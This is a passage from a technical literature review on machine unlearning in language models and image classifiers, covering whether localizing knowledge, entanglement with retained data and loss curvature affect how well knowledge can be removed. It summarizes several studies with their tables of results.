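In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked whether knowing exactly where knowledge is stored would help remove it. They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They first applied the unlearning method NPO to the 10% of value vectors that three existing localization methods had picked out. In both models, applying NPO to a random 10% gave a better balance between forgetting and retaining.

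To rule out bad localization as the reason, they then built models in which the location of the knowledge was known. They trained all of each model's weights on the retain set, then only a random 10% of its value vectors on the forget set, so everything the model learned from the forget set had to be in those vectors. They ran four unlearning methods on those vectors and, separately, on an equally large random set of other vectors.

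The table scores the balance much as Wu and colleagues did, by the area under a curve of retention against forgetting.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, right vectors | Llama 3.1 8B, other vectors | OLMo 2 7B, right vectors | OLMo 2 7B, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO (a preference method similar to NPO) | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
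| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Five runs per setting could miss a small benefit, but they are very unlikely to miss one large enough to make localization worthwhile. Lee and colleagues also tried to make every MLP's output match its output before the forget training. Changing the other vectors achieved this about as well as changing the right ones.

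Two edits can remove the same answer but differ in whether it returns. Suppose the score for an answer is a + b, where a = 3 comes from the weights that hold the fact and b = 0 comes from other weights. Setting a to 0 removes the answer, and so does setting b to −3. Both edits bring the score to 0, so they look the same on the original question. If a question in another format uses only the weights behind a, the answer returns after the second edit but not after the first. Lee and colleagues compared what the models still produced and did not test relearning, so their experiment could not detect this kind of difference.

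### Editing where the model looks up the fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether locating knowledge helps remove it, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. They divide recall into two stages. MLP layers first look up the sport and add it to the representation of the athlete's name, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing score a component by its effect on the answer, so Guo and colleagues suspected that these methods tend to select components from the extraction stage. Editing those components would leave the sport in the representation, where other components could still extract it.

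To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from each layer and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then trained three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, to give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They compared editing the lookup layers, the components that causal tracing selected, and any part of the model.

After the edits, the researchers asked about the athletes in multiple-choice form. Only edits in the lookup layers carried over well to this format, beating the other edits by more than 40% in how often the model gave the new answer. In a second test, the researchers trained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. Models edited with causal tracing gave the true sport for as many as 63% of them, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup layers. Random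 guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so the models edited in the lookup layers were probably still giving many of the false answers they had learned.

The classifier results support the same conclusion. After edits guided by causal tracing, classifiers could still identify the original sport from some early layers with almost 100% accuracy. This fits the doubts that Hase and colleagues raised about causal tracing, and it suggests that a different kind of localization can be useful.

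The relearning result comes from one task. When Guo and colleagues changed the answer for every athlete in a sport, relearning half of the athletes revealed the answer for the rest. On a more varied set of facts, no choice of location allowed much relearning, so the test could not rank the locations. Those facts also had no small set of answers to train classifiers on, so Guo and colleagues had to find the lookup layers by tracing paths between components. Edits in those layers were again the most robust when the questions changed to multiple choice.

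*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports that existing unlearning methods barely change the weight vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppress them while the model runs. Directly deleting those vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

### LACUNA

LACUNA, the testbed by Boglioni and colleagues, allows a more direct check of whether removal changes the right weights. They further trained two OLMo models, with about 1 and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with the profiles of 1,200 invented people. They divided the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set, so the knowledge to be removed was in a known 15% of those weights, scattered through most of the network.

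Boglioni and colleagues measure localization precision by how well the changes made during unlearning separate the right weights from the rest. They score each weight, for example by how far it moved or whether it moved back toward its earlier value. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right weight scores higher than a randomly chosen other weight. It is 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the location and 1 if every right weight scores higher than every other weight.

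The study compared SimNPO with two methods that first choose where to edit. AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME, tries to restrict its edits to directions that leave other facts unchanged. MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the network where the forget and retain data differ. A fourth method, OracleGrad, applies gradient difference but changes only the weights known to hold the forget set.

The table shows the results for email addresses. Recall is the percentage of an answer's tokens the model still predicted correctly. The retain questions were about a different kind of personal detail, which makes the two sets easier to separate.

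| Model and method | Precision (AUC) | Recall, forget set | Recall, retain set | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 |
| 1B, OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |
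| 7B, SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 |
| 7B, OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |

OracleGrad has high precision only because it could not change any other weights. The other methods removed many of the answers even though their precision was close to chance. Although MemFlex seems to match OracleGrad on the 7B model, it left the full retained answers with a probability of almost zero, compared with 99.9% after OracleGrad. Those answers were still the most likely token by token, but only narrowly. SimNPO kept the retained answers at full probability but lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail removed.

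Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the removed details. They fine-tuned the treated models on questions about other invented people, then asked for the details of 100 people in the forget set, making 200 attempts in total for each model. A profile counted as leaked if its details appeared at least once. Many profiles leaked email addresses after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer did after SimNPO, and the fewest did after OracleGrad. AlphaEdit's leaks are weak evidence of resurfacing, since much of the information had never disappeared.

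The ranking was less clear for other details. For phone numbers and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model, although its precision was no better than chance. So imprecise removal can last, at least against a fairly simple attack.

OracleGrad also differs from SimNPO in both its loss and the weights it changes, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by running the same method in both locations, but they did not try to recover the knowledge. A conclusive experiment would run one method on the right weights and, separately, on an equal number of other weights, then attack both models in the same way. Until someone does this, LACUNA provides good but incomplete evidence that targeting the right location makes removal more durable.

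It is also an artificial case, and Boglioni and colleagues caution that knowledge in an ordinary model may not have such a clear location. But the experiment does count against the idea that wide storage by itself prevents clean removal, which is one part of the claim about heavy training. The profiles were spread over 15% of the eligible weights in nearly every layer, and OracleGrad still removed them with little damage when their location was known and the retained profiles were stored elsewhere.

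### Locations that move during training

A correct location can become outdated while a developer is changing the model. Chen and colleagues tracked this while fine-tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification. At each step, they searched for the model's circuit for the task, a small set of components and connections that reproduces its behavior. They measured how much the circuit had changed by adding up the changes in each connection's causal effect since the start.

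The circuits moved considerably, even for tasks that a model could already do, and they moved much more in attention layers than in MLPs. Chen and colleagues associate attention with skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern, and MLPs with facts. If they are right, a map of the circuit made before the edit should stay useful for longer when the target is a fact. When the target is a skill, freezing everything outside the original circuit could block components that the model would have started to use.

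The circuits for well-learned tasks shifted less than those for poorly learned ones. This fits the idea that training makes a capability more stable, but a stable circuit is not necessarily large.

### Does more training spread knowledge more widely?

None of the experiments above varied how often a model had seen a fact and then measured how many weights or neurons held it, so they do not show whether heavier training spreads a fact across more of them, which is the second step of the claim.

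For removal, "wide" should mean that many weights make a noticeable difference to the answer. If it meant that many weights had changed at all, even a fact the model has seen once would count as wide, because ordinary gradient descent changes almost every weight a little at each step.

Some of the results bear indirectly on the effect of heavy reinforcement. Chang and colleagues repeatedly trained their models on a single sentence, changing only 0.1% of the value vectors, until the average loss per token was below 0.05. That corresponds to a probability of about 95% for each correct token. Repetition can thus produce very strong recall without wide storage, at least when training is restricted to a small set of weights.

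LACUNA shows a limit in the other direction. When training on each group of profiles could change only 1% or 2% of the eligible weights, neither model memorized the profiles well enough to be useful. At 5%, both did, though less well than models that could change all their weights. Each group contained 200 people with many details each, far more information than one sentence. The difference suggests that the number of weights needed depends on the amount of information, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to test this.

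In ordinary training, more identical copies of a text the model has already learned well should add little to how it is stored, because their gradients are tiny. But frequent facts usually appear in more wordings and contexts, which could create additional ways for the model to retrieve them.

A direct test would train models on the same kind of fact with different numbers of exposures, then count how many neurons a researcher has to switch off before the model stops giving the right answer. But this count could make a frequent fact look more widely stored than a rare one even when both use the same number of neurons. Suppose 100 neurons support each fact, all equally, and a wrong answer would lead by 2 without them. For the frequent fact, the right answer leads by 6.9 with all the neurons on, so each neuron contributes 0.089 and the researcher has to switch off 78. For the rare fact, the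 right answer leads by 2.2, so each neuron contributes 0.042 and switching off 53 is enough.

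## Shared representations and collateral damage

Boglioni and colleagues could remove widely spread profiles from their LACUNA models partly because the retained profiles used other weights. Ordinary training does not separate knowledge this way. If removal has to change weights that other knowledge also uses, the damage to that knowledge depends on how sensitive it is to the change.

### Why overlap makes removal costly

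Let g be the gradient of the loss on the forget set. A gradient-ascent step of size η adds ηg to the weights, and the forget loss rises by about

η|g|²

Suppose the retain loss is at a minimum. Its gradient is then zero, so a small change to the weights affects it only through its curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum. If the matrix H contains the curvature in every direction, the retain loss rises by about

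½η² gᵀHg

With |g| = 1 and η = 0.1, the forget loss rises by 0.1 whichever way g points. The retain loss rises by 0.0005 if its curvature along g is 0.1, but by 100 times as much, 0.05, if the curvature is 10.

Linear regression shows where the curvature comes from. A step on a forgotten example with features x_f moves the weights along x_f, so the prediction for a retained example x_q shifts in proportion to the overlap x_f · x_q. If the model fitted x_q exactly before the step, its squared error on x_q grows with the square of that overlap. For feature vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.9 causes 81 times the damage of a similarity of 0.1. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves a related result, defining damage as the extra loss compared with a retrained model. The curvature along x_f is proportional to the average squared overlap between x_f and the retained examples. It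 is high when many retained examples rely on the same features, so it depends more on how central those features are than on exposure frequency.

Frequency could still increase the damage, because the weights have to move farther to erase a well-learned fact. Forgetting grows roughly in proportion to the distance they move, while damage grows with the square of that distance. In the earlier two-token example, the correct token led by 6.9 at p = 0.999 and by 2.2 at p = 0.9. If each unit of distance reduces the lead by the same amount, erasing the larger lead means moving about 3.1 times as far and doing about 10 times the damage, even if both facts overlap equally with everything else.

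These formulas hold only for small steps near a minimum, and large models rarely finish training at one. Even at a minimum, the gradients of individual retained examples can cancel out without each being zero, so one step can clearly worsen the loss on some examples and improve it on others while the average barely changes.

### Damage near and far from the target

In language models, the damage is worst close to the removed knowledge. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made 100 forget sets, each with 50 passages on one topic. They removed each set from a separate copy of the model and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. After gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on other topics. NPO and a self-distillation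 method changed the model much less, but the damage was still greatest on the forgotten passages and least on other topics.

Scores on multiple-choice questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. Gradient ascent had therefore disturbed the model's predictions everywhere but removed only a modest part of its ability to answer questions about the target.

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before unlearning, using 80 features of the texts. The best single predictor, ahead of any property of either set alone, was the distance between the average embedding of the forget set and that of the other passages, computed with a separate text-encoding model. None of the features estimated how often the model undergoing unlearning had seen the text.

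Studies that measure closeness inside the model find the same pattern. In *GONE* (2026), the probability of the correct answer differed by 10% between the retained facts most and least similar to the forgotten ones. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also reports greater damage to nearby examples, so its method trains on them more often during unlearning. This damage can be hard to notice because, as *RA²* (2026) describes, the model may answer ordinary retain questions well and become unreliable only when a harmless question mentions something close to the removed subject.

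The evidence from image generators is weaker. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) compares the removal of five concepts, from "snake" to "car". As the estimated overlap with neighboring concepts rose from 0.37 to 0.83, the average score for preserving the neighbors fell from 65.0 to 58.8. Within each of the four removal methods, however, the correlation of overlap with preservation was only between −0.2 and −0.7.

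All of these results are correlations. Knowledge that is close in meaning may differ from distant knowledge in other ways, such as how well the model had learned it.

### Entanglement and memorization in image classifiers

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, compared forget sets that overlapped to different degrees with the rest of the training data. Their entanglement score uses the network's internal representation of each image just before the final layer:

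ES = (V_R + V_S) / ½(|μ_R − μ|² + |μ_S − μ|²)

V_R and V_S are the average squared distances of the retained and forgotten images from the centers of their own sets, μ_R and μ_S, and μ is the center of all the images. The score is high when both sets are widely spread and their centers are close together. It can be misleading, because if the forget set formed a ring around the retain set, the two sets would have the same center and the score would be infinite even though they didn't overlap.

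For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Zhao and colleagues built three forget sets of 3,000 images, with scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They measured success by comparing the treated model with a retrained one:

ToW = (1 − d_S)(1 − d_R)(1 − d_T)

Here d_S, d_R and d_T are the differences in accuracy between the two models on the forget set, the retain set and new test images. The formula gives 1 when the two models have the same accuracy on all three.

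They ran a second comparison with sets that differed in memorization. An image's memorization score is the probability that a model trained with it classifies it correctly, minus the probability for a model trained without it. Ordinary images score near 0, and odd or mislabeled ones can score near 1. The table gives ToW for both comparisons.

| Method | Low entanglement | Medium | High | Low memorization | Medium | High |
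|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| SalUn | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that unlearning gets harder with both entanglement and memorization, but part of the apparent effect of entanglement is an effect of memorization. Average memorization scores rose with entanglement, from 0.08 to 0.39, so the more entangled sets contained more to forget. Even the model that had undergone no unlearning scored lower on the high-entanglement set (0.76) than on the low-entanglement set (0.94), and collateral damage cannot explain that drop.

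The results for methods that train on wrong labels are harder to explain away. A method that assigns random labels scored 0.44 on the most entangled set, far below the 0.76 for leaving the model unchanged. Zhao and colleagues suggest that forcing a wrong label on one image also pulls its close neighbors in the retain set toward that label. SalUn works similarly but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. It did best on highly memorized images, which a retrained model would also get wrong.

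The memorization results do not support the claim about heavy reinforcement, because the score does not measure how many times the model saw an example. An ordinary photograph of a car scores near 0 because the model learns the same thing from thousands of other photographs. If the training data contained 100 identical copies of an odd image, each copy would also score near 0, however well the model knew the image, because leaving out one copy would change almost nothing. The easy cases are easy because a model retrained without those images would still classify them correctly. In the terms of Triantafillou and colleagues, the score predicts the difficulty of untraining rather than the difficulty of unlearning.

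### Six models with different degrees of separation

Zhao and colleagues compared different forget sets in the same model, so the sets could have differed in more than entanglement. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) changed the model and kept the data and unlearning methods the same.

They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia (about 3.7 billion tokens). Biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment were the adjacent set, and all other articles were the retain set.

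The researchers varied the entanglement with the gradient masking method of Shilov and colleagues. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. While masking was on, biology articles updated only the reserved parts. For a random 10% of the other articles, the model ran with those parts switched off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining 90% updated the whole network. The six models used masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training and trained normally before that. Wybitul and colleagues wanted only to separate biology from other knowledge, so they did not delete the reserved parts afterwards.

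They then checked that the separation had worked. For each text, they averaged the final layer's representations over all tokens and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a cloud of points for each subject area. They compared the clouds with three measures:

- Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score;
- maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between the averages of the two clouds after a nonlinear transformation;
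- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over many random directions.

On all three measures, biology moved further from the retain set as masking increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, leaving three models with less separation and three with more. Biology also moved away from the adjacent subjects, by about two-thirds as much. The adjacent and retain sets moved apart too, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retain set did. Wybitul and colleagues suspect this happened because medical and chemical articles contain some biology that nobody had labeled as biology.

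Finally, they applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) combines gradient ascent with a retain loss and gives slightly more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values, and it doesn't use the biology text. RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of the text to be forgotten. They ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds per setting. They stopped a run once the biology loss slightly exceeded that of a model trained without biology, because any further rise would reflect general damage.

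The table compares the three most separated models with the ordinary one at the point where the biology loss had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct next token in a biology text had fallen by about a third.

| Method | Rise in retain loss | Rise in adjacent loss |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times lower | about 4 times lower |
| WDR | about 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error ranges | lower on average, with overlapping error ranges |
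| RMU | about 4 times lower | no clear difference |

Adjacent subjects were the harder test because they are closest to biology and no method protected them by training on them. Under WGA, separation still helped as much on these subjects as on the retain set, which is the clearest evidence in the study.

The results for RMU are less clear. Retain losses rose only about a hundredth as much as under WDR, so small errors matter more. The model with 20% masking also did about as well under RMU as the three most separated models, although all three measures placed it in the less separated group. Wybitul and colleagues trained only one model at each level of masking and repeated only the unlearning with different seeds, so chance variation in training could have produced this exception. The study in effect compares two groups of three models.

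Wybitul and colleagues also caution that masking may have changed properties of the models besides entanglement. Localization is a likely candidate, since masking also concentrates biology in the reserved parts. But the methods received no information about those parts, and Lee and colleagues found that directing unlearning at the right weights hardly improved the balance between forgetting and retaining. This makes entanglement the more plausible explanation, though localization could still have contributed.

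Equal forgetting here means an equal rise in loss, which doesn't guarantee that equal amounts of knowledge were removed. RMU appeared to have almost no side effects, but the relearning test by Shilov and colleagues suggested that most of the biology knowledge remains in the model afterward.

A method applied after training supports the same conclusion. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a loss that pushes the representations of text to be forgotten away from those of text to be retained. In the best case, this lowered the measured entanglement from 92.2 to 11.1 without making the model worse on the retain set. In one test, the researchers first reshaped the representations without trying to make the model forget anything. An ordinary unlearning method then worked better than it had on the original model.

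### Does exposure raise entanglement?

These experiments support the third step of the claim, that overlap makes removal more damaging. They don't support the second step, because all six of Wybitul and colleagues' models were trained on the same articles equally often. No published experiment seems to have varied how often a model is trained on a fact and then measured how much the fact overlaps with retained knowledge.

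The closest experiment is Ghosal and colleagues' comparison of repeated stories with repeated random strings, but every item in it appeared 128 times. They do propose how repetition could increase overlap. When a text appeared once every 40 training steps, the model learned it, partly forgot it while training on other texts, then learned it again. They think these cycles spread the memorized text through the whole network, but they tracked only the loss on the text, which does not show where the model stored it. The model also has less time to forget texts that appear more often, so the cycles might be milder for very frequent texts.

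Evidence from adding facts suggests that the amount of training matters less than how much the new material overlaps with what the model already knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that teaching a model thousands of new facts lowered its accuracy on facts it already knew by about 15 percentage points. When the new facts used invented names that resembled real ones, forgetting grew sharply with the number of facts, but when they used random identifiers, the model forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. The experiment varied the number of facts, not how often each was repeated, but it shows that a very large amount of training can leave other knowledge intact if the overlap is small.

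*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) proposes that a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal exceeds the interference from other facts. More frequent facts have a stronger signal, while interference depends mainly on the size of the model and is roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for facts. Extra exposure would then make a fact easier to recall without directly increasing its overlap with others. This is an assumption of the theory, not a measurement of overlap.

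Frequent subjects tend to have more connections to other subjects. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored questions about Harry Potter and US senators by how many people and things they named, and by how close these were to the most prominent ones in a network of names that occur together. Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights answered higher-scoring questions correctly more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). The correlations stayed positive, at 0.16 to 0.33, after training the models to give generic answers instead. They turned negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, after gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, which means better-connected facts were more likely to disappear.

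Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared weights. If many facts in the forget set use the same weights, gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly, which makes forgetting faster. The gradients of 100 facts, if equally long, add up to a step 100 times as long as a single gradient when they all point the same way, but only 10 times as long when they are at right angles to each other. Shared weights could also help explain why removing popular facts sometimes caused more collateral damage in the experiments by Borisiuk and colleagues, since forgetting does more harm when the forget set overlaps with the retain set.

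To test whether connectedness causes these effects, Shah and colleagues reworded questions to name more or fewer connected people and things. Recall changed in the direction the correlations predicted. But naming more people also gives the model more clues, so the test measures the effect of a question's wording more than how the fact is stored. The starting accuracies also fit the correlations poorly. After gradient ascent, the model answered 13% of the low-scoring questions correctly and 37% of the high-scoring ones, whereas a negative correlation would suggest the reverse.

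The biography models of Krishnan and colleagues would be well suited to filling this gap. Before removal, they were about equally accurate on people with many biographies and people with few, so a researcher could compute gᵀHg for both groups and see whether exposure had changed the overlap.

### Steering around the overlap

If the damage depends on the direction the weights move in, a method could search for a less harmful direction. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, do this for small classifiers in two stages. They divide the retain set into adjacent examples, such as other fish when the target is aquarium fish, and remote ones. The first stage raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on the remote examples at its original value. It ignores the adjacent examples, and performance on them usually drops.

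The second stage repairs them. Let r be the gradient of the loss on adjacent examples, and V the plane that contains the gradients of the forget loss and the remote loss. The method moves the weights along

−(r − proj_V r)

where proj_V r is the part of r that lies in V. The remaining direction is at right angles to both gradients, so a small step lowers the adjacent loss and leaves the other two losses unchanged except for terms of order η², which come from curvature.

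This works in theory but failed in practice when Cheng and colleagues held only the average forget loss constant. Suppose two forgotten images each have a loss of 5. Repairing their neighbors might lower one loss to 0.1 and raise the other to 9.9. The average is still 5, but the model recognizes one of the images again. Cheng and colleagues add a penalty that sorts the losses before and after the step and averages the squared differences. In this example the penalty is 24, even though the average loss hasn't changed. Without the penalty, accuracy on new images of aquarium fish recovered to 14%. The penalty kept it at 2%, but accuracy on the other fish was 78% instead of 87%.

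The table shows accuracy on new test examples, in percent, before and after the full method.

| Forgotten examples | Forgotten | Adjacent | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquarium fish (CIFAR-100) | 90 → 2 | 80 → 78 | 85 → 81 |
| Dogs (Tiny ImageNet) | 89 → 3 | 95 → 91 | 93 → 89 |
| Mislabeled toxic comments (ToxiGen) | 78 → 14 | 95 → 86 | 86 → 85 |
| One group of faces (CelebA) | 81 → 25 | 90 → 75 | 91 → 92 |

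On aquarium fish, a competing method called DELETE cut accuracy to 1% on the forgotten images, but also to 3% on the other fish. Much of the collateral damage under existing methods therefore comes from the path they take and is avoidable. Damage is harder to avoid when the forgotten and adjacent images are very similar. In the face test, both sets showed unsmiling women and differed only in whether the women looked young or wore glasses, and accuracy on the adjacent images fell by 15 points.

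These results are stronger evidence of selective behavior than of removal. The CIFAR-100 model used broad labels such as "fish", so a model retrained without aquarium fish would probably still label many of them as fish. A model that recognizes most other fish but almost never gives that label to an aquarium fish must still distinguish the two, so it has kept some knowledge of what aquarium fish look like. Cheng and colleagues deliberately aimed for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set rather than a match with a retrained model.

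The method also needs examples of the adjacent knowledge it is supposed to protect. These are easy to collect when the dataset already groups its images into families, but they would be much harder to collect for biology in a language model, where the adjacent knowledge includes parts of medicine, cooking, farming and crime fiction.

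## Skills that serve much of the training objective

Most of the capabilities tested so far are facts or memorized passages, and few of a model's predictions depend on any one of them. Skills such as following grammar or keeping track of who did what help with a large share of all text. If broad usefulness makes a skill harder to remove, these skills should be harder to remove than a narrow skill trained just as much. The ideal experiment would fix the amount of training and vary how many kinds of text a skill helps with, but nobody seems to have run it. Researchers have instead sorted a model's weights by how much of its text depends on them, or removed one kind of training text and looked at which abilities got worse.

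### Sorting weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, decomposed the weights of OLMo 2 7B into directions and sorted them by how sharply the loss curves along each. They deleted the weights' components in the flattest directions, where moving the weights does the least damage, then tested which abilities the model had lost.

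The method treats one weight matrix W at a time. Let a be the list of numbers that enters the matrix at some token, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. Adding a small multiple ε of the matrix uvᵀ to W changes the loss by about

ε (u · g)(v · a)

Here v is a pattern in the input, and u is the direction in which the output moves when that pattern is present. If the next tokens used to compute g come from the model's own predictions, the average curvature along uvᵀ equals the average square of (u · g)(v · a). An approximation called K-FAC replaces the average of this product with a product of two averages:

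curvature of uᵢvⱼᵀ ≈ λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ = average of (uᵢ · g)² and μⱼ = average of (vⱼ · a)²

The uᵢ are the eigenvectors of the average of ggᵀ, and the vⱼ those of the average of aaᵀ. The matrix is then a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The edit ranks the pieces by λᵢμⱼ, keeps the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the other Cᵢⱼ to zero. Merullo and colleagues estimated the averages from about 20 million tokens. They edited two MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer model and kept 60% of the curvature.

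Memorization ranks low when curvature is averaged over many examples, even though earlier studies found very sharp curvature around single memorized examples. Suppose that each of 1,000 passages has a private direction, used by no other passage, with a curvature of 100, and that a shared direction has a curvature of 1 for every passage. Averaged over the passages, each private direction has a curvature of 0.1, while the shared one still has 1. The edit would delete the private directions first, although each passage depends on its own far more than on the shared one.

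The ranking therefore comes close to measuring centrality, but frequency also affects it. If one passage made up a tenth of the text, its private direction would average 10 and outrank the shared one. But a model would probably predict such a passage with near certainty, which lowers the curvature. For a token with probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to that token's logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. Repeating a memorized text more often therefore does not necessarily move it out of the flat directions.

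### What the edit removes

The researchers collected training passages that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens. The curvature edit reduced exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4% on passages held back for testing, and to 16.1% on famous historical quotations. BalancedSubnet, a method that learns from examples of memorized text which weights to switch off, reduced it to 6.0% on the passages but only to 60.0% on the quotations. The curvature edit thus carried over better to a different kind of memorized text.

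It also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 20%, from 19.0 to 22.8, slightly less than BalancedSubnet did. The curvature ranking may not be necessary, because deleting the smallest singular values of the matrices, which requires no curvature data, left recitation at 3.0% and 17.5% with a perplexity of 22.5. For both methods, the researchers used memorized examples to choose which layers to edit.

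The same kind of edit removed memorization from an image classifier with no apparent loss of accuracy. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier with random labels on 10% of the images, so it could only memorize those labels. The edit reduced the share of these images that got the memorized label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share that got the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

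The effects on the language model's other abilities varied widely. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | Main requirement | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | Logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |
| TriviaQA with a relevant article | Finding an answer in a text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| TriviaQA without the article | Recalling a fact | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| PopQA | Recalling a fact | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
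| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Multistep arithmetic | Calculation | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
| Training passages | Recitation | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |

The two versions of TriviaQA provide a fairly clean comparison. The edited model could still understand a trivia question and find the answer in an article, but it was worse at answering from memory.

The loss in arithmetic was also specific. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly arrived at 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them to get 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at 26%.

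### How a common skill can be narrow

Arithmetic is surprisingly close to recitation for such a basic skill. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized common sums, or that it calculates with directions that few other inputs use. They cite one study that describes arithmetic in language models as a collection of rules of thumb, and another in which models add numbers by a method resembling trigonometry. Their own results do not settle which explanation is right.

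Under either explanation, arithmetic may be common in the training data without being central to the training objective. Sums may appear in millions of documents, but the exact result determines only a few tokens in each.

Arithmetic may also suffer most because it requires precision. A small error in an addition makes the answer wrong, whereas a model that is slightly less sure of a Boolean expression can still pick the right one of two answers. An edit that disturbed all computations equally would therefore hurt arithmetic most. But one measurement suggests that precision isn't the whole explanation. Before any editing, arithmetic problems activated the flat directions unusually strongly compared with ordinary text, while questions that came with the relevant fact activated them much less than memorized passages did. These differences matched which tasks later suffered, but the comparison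 covered only a few tasks.

A flat direction can also matter to many inputs. A model that adds well gives nearly all the probability to one value for each digit, and such predictions contribute little curvature even if many inputs rely on the same weights. Judging by curvature would therefore make arithmetic look more peripheral than it is.

The edit affected some facts more than others. The model kept most of its accuracy on relations such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, but lost 78% of it on companies and their chief executives. Merullo and colleagues had ordered these relations roughly by frequency, and the frequent ones generally survived better. This suggests that frequent facts depend more on directions that other inputs also use, and it is some of the most direct evidence for the claim's second step. But the relations differ in more than frequency. A country's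 largest city is often its capital, so a model can guess it more easily than an executive's name. The ordering also came from an earlier model with different training data.

The edit removed recitation and many facts along with arithmetic, so it is not a way to remove arithmetic alone. Researchers have done that by distillation, which a later section covers. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that their edit erased anything permanently, and they expect memorized text to tend to resurface after further training.

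### Removing whole kinds of training text

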